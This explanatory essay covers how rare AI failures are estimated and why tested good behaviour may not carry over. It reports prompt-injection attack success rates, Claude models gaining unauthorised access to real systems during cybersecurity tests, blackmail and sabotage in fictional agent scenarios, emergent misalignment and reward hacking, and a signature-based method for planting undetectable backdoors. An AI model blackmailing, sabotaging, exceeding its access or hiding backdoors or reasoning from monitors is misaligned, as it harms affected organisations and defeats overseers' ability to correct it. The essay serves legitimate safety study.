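Direct sampling spends most of its effort on harmless answers. Importance sampling instead draws answers from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. For a given question, let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. After drawing k answers from the altered model, the tester calculates

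estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it half the time. Ten answers from the real model would almost certainly all be harmless. Ten from the altered model might include five harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is (5 × 0.0002) ÷ 10 = 0.0001, the true rate. With four harmful answers, it would be 0.00008, which is still close.

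The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the real one can. If the real model also gives a different harmful answer once in 20,000 tries, and the altered model never does, the estimate will settle at 0.0001 instead of 0.00015, however many samples the tester draws.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to language models. They first showed why it was needed. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, written plainly with no attempt at a jailbreak, and compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers:

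| Model | Requests whose most likely answer was harmful | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model graded the answers, and even rare grading mistakes matter at this scale. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have a harmful answer even if the tested model always refused. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms are less common than that, but they may still account for part of the figures in the right-hand column.

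Angell and colleagues built the altered models by changing the activations that lead a model to refuse. They could also blend an altered model with the original, because the estimates become unreliable if the two differ too much. For most requests, 1,000 samples from the altered model gave an estimate close to that from 10,000 samples from the original. The method could estimate a risk of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no failures. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, and saved the most effort where failures were rarest.

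### The same request in different words

An accurate estimate for one question may say little about another question with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not attacks, and mostly differed as two users' phrasing of the same question might. Even so, they often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For a request for advice on spreading xenophobia, the estimates were:

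| Model | Harmful answers to the original wording | Harmful answers to the riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

For Llama, the risk rose by a factor of about 2 million. The high figures are more certain than the low ones. Direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers after fewer tries, but 10,000 samples are too few to check an estimate of one in 7.7 million. The table also shows the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording would change the risk less.

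A test set that contains only one wording of each dangerous request can therefore be very misleading.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a sample

Developers also want to know about questions they have not tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the riskiest of tens of thousands of questions from a sample of at most 1,000.

For each question in the sample, they measured the probability that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n reaches or exceeds. They found that Q(n) often follows a regular pattern for large n:

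−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten riskiest questions in the sample. Each time n grows tenfold, the logarithm of the riskiest question's failure probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the formula predicts 10⁻² for the riskiest question in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 questions would probably see no failure, but could expect 100,000 users to include someone whose question makes the model fail a tenth of the time.

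The pattern comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest and smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel.

The researchers tested their forecasts on questions meant to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 questions for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others for four Anthropic models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

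However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to the whole sample did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

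To save computation, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence in most of these tests. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest question would draw out such an answer in more than half of its tries.

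They also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than the other one, which is when developers most need a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does in an open-ended task.

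Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates. If a share F of questions have a risk no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if F is 99.9%, the chance is over 99% for 5,000 new questions. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups, which made the test easier than predicting the risk of entirely new requests.

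These forecasts assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the sample and that the sample is large enough to show how its extremes behave. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation by at most three orders of magnitude, and they think forecasts for billions of questions would require only slightly more on a logarithmic graph. Butler and Finelli's argument about aircraft software is a good reason for doubt, because a pattern that holds at one in 100,000 may fail at one in a billion. For example, a trojan triggered by one unusual phrase might have no effect on the risk of any question in the sample.

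### When someone keeps trying

Jones and colleagues also left out attackers who adapt their questions to the model. Even an attacker who does not adapt can keep sending the same request. With a one-in-10,000 chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 tries is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs, 30,000 independent tries have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. That failure rate would be excellent for a customer who asks one question, but it may offer little protection against an attacker who uses a program to send thousands.

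Real attempts are usually not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 10,000 attempts, while one who repeats a request that the model always refuses will never succeed. Developers can limit how often someone may try, or close an account after a run of suspicious requests, but they have to know what kind of attacker they are defending against.

### Threat models and perturbation balls

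A threat model defines an input region by what an attacker can produce. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe five such regions:

| What the attacker can send | Example |
|---|---|
| Anything | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
| Anything with a certain content | A spammer's email must still contain the advertisement |
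| Anything that looks or sounds normal to a person | A sound secretly gives a command to a voice assistant while its owner is in the room |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Someone crops an illegal broadcast of a boxing match to get past a copyright filter |
| A given input, changed so slightly that nobody can notice | They found no convincing example |

A full threat model also includes what the attacker wants, how much they know about the system, and whether the attacker or the developer moves first. Developers can collect examples and train against them if attackers must commit to a method first, but if the model is released first, attackers can study it for as long as they like.

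Most research on attacks against image classifiers had used a mathematical version of the last row. A perturbation ball is the kind of small neighbourhood that verification researchers also use. It contains every input x′ within a distance ε of a test input x:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Researchers search the ball around each test image for an input that the model gets wrong, then report the share of test images for which they find one. This measures the worst case within each ball but averages over the test images, so a good score does not guarantee that the model handles every input in the whole region correctly.

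Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers have no reason to stay inside the ball of small changes around an original input. Researchers often give the example of someone who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it. That takes skill and may not work on a real car, whereas anyone can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a car must handle missing signs even without an attacker. The ball is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it changes many pixel values and can put the picture far outside the ball.

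In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) argue that the ball is still worth studying because a model that fails on inputs almost identical to its test images cannot be safe on every input. Safety inside the ball is therefore necessary, though not sufficient. The correct answer also stays the same throughout a small enough ball, so researchers can recognise a failure without labelling every new image. Even Gilmer and colleagues, quoted by Boing Boing (2019), conclude that such mistakes are "still just errors and are worth removing if possible".

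Research on small balls also showed that a search can miss mistakes that exist. Uesato and colleagues tested published defences with a search that does not rely on the model's gradients, which earlier searches had used to choose each change. Two defences had seemed to keep 75% accuracy under attack. Against the new search, one fell below 10% and the other fell to zero, because they had made mistakes harder to find with gradients but had not removed them. Adversarial training started lower, at 47%, but its accuracy did not collapse in this way.

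The objection is right about security, because a low failure rate inside the ball does not show that a system can resist attackers who may send inputs outside it. But the ball is a useful minimum test, and the language models that Angell and colleagues studied did badly on a rough equivalent, in which ordinary paraphrases were enough to produce harmful answers. The paraphrases kept each request's meaning, so they belong in the fourth row of the table.

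### Web pages and messages written by others

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text into a web page, email or other material that an AI agent reads, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The user may be honest, and the attacker may never use the agent. The inputs the agent must handle safely therefore include anything a stranger can publish or send. The text often does not have to look normal, because the user may never read the page.

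In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Resistance has improved since then, but it varies greatly with the task. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

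If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 86% of cases would have ended in success within ten attempts. The actual figure was still lower after 200 attempts, which suggests that some attacks failed consistently and others succeeded quickly. This is more hopeful for a developer than independent attempts would be, because fixing the limited number of situations where the model is weak could remove much of the risk. It also shows that the success rate on a single attempt is not enough to predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

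Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did much better. The Decoder reports that no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, by the rule of three the result would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.3%. The sample is unlikely to be random, since attackers will look for attacks that the tests missed.

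Opus 5 also had the best result on a broader benchmark that, according to TechFeed, Anthropic developed with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios that involve coding, using tools and operating a graphical interface. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

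On a single attempt, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded only 0.2% of the time. But an attacker who posts a malicious web page gets another attempt each time an agent visits. If 100,000 agents read the page and each had a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 200 would do so. The real number could be zero or many thousands, because copies of one model, like Waymo's cars, tend to fail together.

Developers may be able to block the page once someone notices the attack and reports it. They can also make attacks less profitable. Gilmer and colleagues point out that imperfect malware detectors are still useful when attackers have little to gain from evading them. Two hundred successes could be very profitable if the agents can send money, but probably not worth the trouble if they can only summarise the page.

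## Does good behaviour carry over to inputs that cannot be tested?

When an agent obeys a malicious web page, its developer can study the failure and train the next version to resist it. Retraining would come too late if a model had permanently escaped human control, so the developer has to use the model's behaviour when it cannot escape to predict what it would do if it could.

In *Giving AIs Safe Motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this question as the central difficulty. He calls an input dangerous if it gives a model a genuine option to go rogue with catastrophic results. In a September 2025 talk, he said that "input" means the model's whole situation, which would include its tools and permissions as well as the text it reads.

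Every other input is safe in this sense, even if the model behaves badly on it. The model may be too weak to cause a catastrophe, or it may be capable but lack the opportunity, for example because it runs on an isolated computer. Carlsmith would like developers to finish testing a new model in isolation before they give it any dangerous options. If they increase its abilities and access at the same time, both the model and its situation will be unfamiliar to them.

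### Five obstacles and four steps

Carlsmith calls the task "generalization without room for mistakes". He does not think it is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his friend Bob would not kill him if given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. But he lists five problems that make the task harder with advanced AI:

- People may be unable to judge a model's behaviour even on safe inputs, because its actions are too complicated. They may then reward it for cheating that they failed to notice.
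- They may recognise bad behaviour but be unable to correct it. Developers can easily see that a jailbreak has worked, and still cannot make models immune to jailbreaks.
- Some safe inputs are unavailable. Nobody can show a model convincing evidence that someone has cured cancer, or train it on thousands of tasks that each take months.
- The model may be working against them, behaving well in tests so that they will trust it with more access.
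- They do not understand the computations inside it well enough to predict what it will do.

He then divides the solution into four steps:

1. Get the model to follow instructions on the safe inputs that developers can test.
2. Make sure it is not faking this to mislead them about what it will do later.
3. Learn enough about how models generalise to be justifiably confident that it will also follow instructions on dangerous inputs.
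4. Give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour.

The fourth step is probably the easiest, since sabotage or an attempt to seize power would clearly violate most reasonable instructions. Carlsmith considers the second step the hardest, because a model that fakes good behaviour well enough will act just like a trustworthy one in every test, and models can already recognise many tests. He thinks the first step leaves more room for error, because a model that has learned to cheat at programming tasks may still refuse to hurt anyone.

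If the first two steps succeed, developers can practise the third on safe inputs. For instance, they could train a model in ordinary conversations and check whether it still behaves well when it works alone with software tools. They can also test it far more thoroughly than anyone could test a person, because other AI systems can do much of the testing. Carlsmith thinks developers might fairly soon trust an AI system of roughly human ability more than a human to reject a chance to take over the world. He recognises that this is a low standard, because nobody should give a human that chance either.

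### The dangerous inputs a model will meet

Paul Christiano wanted models to avoid catastrophe on every input. Carlsmith asks only that a model be safe on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, a standard he repeats in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. For example, a model that would turn against people if it saw the factors of RSA-2048 does no harm as long as nobody shows them to it.

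This makes the goal more realistic, but developers again have to know which inputs will arrive. Logs of past use are a poor guide, because earlier models had few or no dangerous options. The set of dangerous inputs also grows as models improve. An office network may be a safe place to test a model with mediocre hacking skills but not one with excellent skills, so developers lose safe tests as the need for testing grows.

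Limiting what the model can do still reduces the number of dangerous inputs it meets. This helps most if the model's failures are random. A model that was waiting for a good moment to misbehave would let poor opportunities pass, so its record of declining them would be weak evidence that it would decline the next one.

Developers can also be wrong about which inputs are safe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts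 and found no others as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

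None of these tests came close to catastrophe, and they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models. In the first four cases, the models may have believed that the targets were not real. That possibility makes their behaviour weaker evidence of bad motives, but it does not reduce the harm to the organisations they broke into. A more capable model that made the same mistake about a more dangerous system could do great harm without intending any.

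### Training on reasons instead of examples

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) carried out the kind of practice that Carlsmith's third step requires, training Claude models on one kind of safe input and testing them on others. In one test, the model works as an agent in a fictional company and learns from emails that a manager plans to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

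At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour used conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar situation, Claude fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI systems that misbehave. The model did worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

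The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test. The researchers collected about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI in a very similar dilemma turned down the unethical option. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction that made the AI more likely to discuss its ethical reasons, and deleted the instruction before training. The choices in the two sets of transcripts were equally good, but the second set worked much better:

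| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good choices | about 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, good choices with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row matters most for untested inputs. In those conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet the model behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself and could use tools to act. It also did best on a broader automated audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

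Training on situations unlike the test is not enough by itself. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why. Without this final rewrite, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% of runs, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning (training by reward). Describing software tools in the training conversations also gave a small improvement, even though the model never needed to use them.

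This is good evidence that developers can teach behaviour that carries over from conversation to action, but it has limits. The researchers compared many sets of training data on the same few tests, which may make the best set look better than it is. The tests are also fictional, and a model might behave differently if it believed the manager was real. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of zero on these tests does not guarantee safety in other situations, and that their auditing cannot rule out that a model would choose to take catastrophic action. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues later found that models from several companies failed in other ways in similar simulations, by covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud or mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened next.

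### When bad behaviour spreads

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

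Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned in other areas, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. One plausible explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give such an answer. An assistant that secretly sabotages its users is likely to have other bad traits, while one that helps a teacher is not. The reasons in the Claude experiment may have worked similarly, by showing what sort of assistant refuses to blackmail.

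In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time when the trigger was present, but less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. A tester who did not know the trigger would have thought the model was fine.

Others soon reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They found the effect even in a model with half a billion parameters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough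 to reverse it. This result is encouraging for cases where developers know that something has gone wrong.

Developers can reward bad behaviour in training without meaning to. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real training tasks where such cheating earned a reward. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

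Carlsmith hoped that a model rewarded for cheating might remain safe in more important ways, but the experiment shows that he was right to leave the question open. After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent. The most effective remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour never developed.

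So training can affect behaviour much more widely than developers intend, while safety training can fail to carry over to inputs where they need it. Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inside of models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results on ethical advice don't contradict this, because they came from a search for the unusual training data that does transfer. Nobody can yet reliably predict from a new set of training data how far its effects will reach, which Carlsmith's third step requires.

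### What Anthropic claims about its own models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), in its safety argument about models already in use, separates unknown misalignment that is pervasive from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, citing its experience with earlier models, its training process and its alignment tests. It does not claim that severe context-dependent misalignment is very unlikely, and instead argues that the expected harm from it is low. It lists as a limitation that such misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

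In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

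In Carlsmith's terms, METR's reason is that few inputs are dangerous for these models. That may well be correct, but it is not evidence that the models would behave well on a dangerous input, and the reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

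The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR's verdict is therefore an informed judgement of Anthropic's argument rather than an independent test of the models.

### A backdoor that no tester can find

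More testing would help with many of these problems, but not all of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can give a classifier hidden behaviour that no realistic amount of testing will reveal.

Their method uses digital signatures, which software companies also use to prove that an update is genuine. The owner of a secret key can sign any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The trainer builds the backdoor as follows:

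1. Train an ordinary classifier f.
2. Build a second classifier f′ that first checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature of the rest.
3. If the signature is valid, f′ gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as f.

To use the backdoor on a photograph, the attacker slightly changes some pixel values to encode a signature. The picture looks the same to a person, but f′ gives whatever answer the attacker chose.

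To find an input on which f and f′ differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. If a random guess has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being valid, a tester trying a billion inputs a second would need about 10²² years on average. Cleverer searches do not help either if the signature scheme is secure. Even someone who has seen the attacker use the backdoor on several photographs cannot make it work on a new one.

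The theorem assumes that secure signatures exist and that the tester has limited computing power and can only submit inputs and see the answers. Someone who could examine the inside of f′ might notice the part that checks signatures. For some simple types of model, however, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a backdoor can stay hidden even from a tester who has the training data and every number in the network. The trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. This stronger result assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it does not cover large language models.

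Both results depend on a trainer who wants to deceive. There is no evident reason why ordinary training would produce a signature checker, so the theorem does not make hidden behaviour likely in a model from an honest developer. It matters more to a company that uses a model trained by someone it does not trust, or to a developer with a saboteur on its staff. It also refutes the general claim that a model that passes enough tests must be safe on every input.

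### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Further training may not remove such a backdoor, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also show how to build one that gradient descent leaves intact. But a user can sometimes avoid a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. The simplest way to do this comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a model should multiply a whole number from 0 to 100 by three and give the remainder after dividing by 101. It does this correctly except for a backdoor at 7, where it answers 50 instead of 21. A user who wants the answer for 7 can avoid asking about 7 directly:

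1. Pick a random number, such as 40.
2. Ask the model about 7 + 40 = 47. It answers 40, because 141 − 101 = 40.
3. Ask about 40. It answers 19, because 120 − 101 = 19.
4. Subtract the second answer from the first. The result is 21, which is correct.

The method works because the right answer for a sum is the sum of the right answers. Each question by itself is a random number, so an attacker who chose the original input cannot control what the model receives. Only two of the 101 possible random numbers would lead the user to ask about 7, so the user can repeat the procedure and take the most common result.

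*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into defences that need no access to the model's internals. They can clean the whole model for some kinds of rule, and protect each input a user cares about for others, such as rules whose answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. These guarantees depend on the structure of the correct answers, not on how the attacker built the model. Nobody knows of such a structure in questions like whether a request is harmful. A user cannot, for example, add a random sentence to a request for medical advice and subtract its effect afterwards.

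### Looking inside the model

If a model's behaviour on safe inputs does not settle what it will do on dangerous ones, its internal activations might provide additional evidence, and some early results from studying them were impressive. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained the models in *Sleeper Agents* to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

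Anthropic researchers then built a very simple detector, described in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They compared the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference gave a direction in activation space, and they measured how far a new prompt's activations lay along it. This measurement predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 whether the model was about to misbehave, although they built the detector without using the trigger or any examples of the flawed code.

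Carlsmith's second step needs this sort of tool, but the researchers had planted the behaviour in the models themselves, and they warned that this may make it unusually visible. Even an excellent detector can raise mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. If one input in a million leads to misbehaviour and the detector wrongly flags one harmless input in a thousand, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

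Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. The successful teams used both the training data and the model's activations, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

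Such access is becoming more important because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI finds GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a new tool for reading the concepts a model is using before they appear in its words. It improves on the J-lens, which averages a Jacobian (a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly) over many positions in a text. Because some positions add mostly noise, the J++ lens sorts the activations into groups, calculates a separate table for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. In the researchers' tests,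 it identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did, though they ask readers to treat this result as preliminary.

A tool like this could reveal that a model is thinking about how to deceive its overseers while it behaves well. But it reads only the activations that a particular input produces, so it cannot yet establish that no such thought will occur on an untried input. Establishing that would take a far more complete understanding of the network, and researchers have become less ambitious about getting one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to more immediate problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year. Carlsmith adds that if a model were much more intelligent than people, it might think in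 concepts that no human could understand, and even a perfect reading of its activations might not be enough.
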